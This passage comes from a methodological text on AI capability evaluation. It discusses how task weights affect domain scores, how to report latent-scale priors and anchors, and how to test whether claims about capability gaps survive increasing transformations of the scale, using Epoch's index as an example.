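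A domain score is broader, and differences between domain scores have a size, measured as a share of the tasks. That size depends on the mix of tasks. In the averaging example, B beats A when the domain draws equally on both capabilities, but A wins if more than about two thirds of the tasks draw on its stronger one. The evaluator should therefore publish the list of tasks and their weights. Latent scales can hide a similar choice. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much in their fit, although the questions would be the same.

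If the evaluator reports a latent capability, readers need to know the prior's family, centre and width, which items or models anchor the scale, and how the estimates change when these do. Zhu recommends carrying the uncertainty in capability into every published statistic and testing the spacing of the scale as well as the rankings.

An evaluator can check any claim about averages, gaps or rates by repeating the calculation on several increasing transformations of the scale. Expected scores on an easy, a medium and a hard benchmark are a sensible choice, because each describes something a user might care about. The evaluator should choose the scales before seeing the results, since someone who tries enough of them can find one that gives the preferred answer. The evaluator should also transform the whole posterior instead of a single estimate, so that the uncertainty carries over.

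This check can expose a fragile claim, but passing it can't prove that a scale is interval. If two gaps are both greater than zero and don't overlap, some increasing transformation will always make either one the larger. So it also helps to report how uneven the scale would have to be to overturn the claim. On Epoch's index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 1.6 times the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That order reverses only if a unit in the lower range is worth, on average, more than 1.6 times a unit in the upper range. Readers can then judge whether they know enough about the scale to rule that out.
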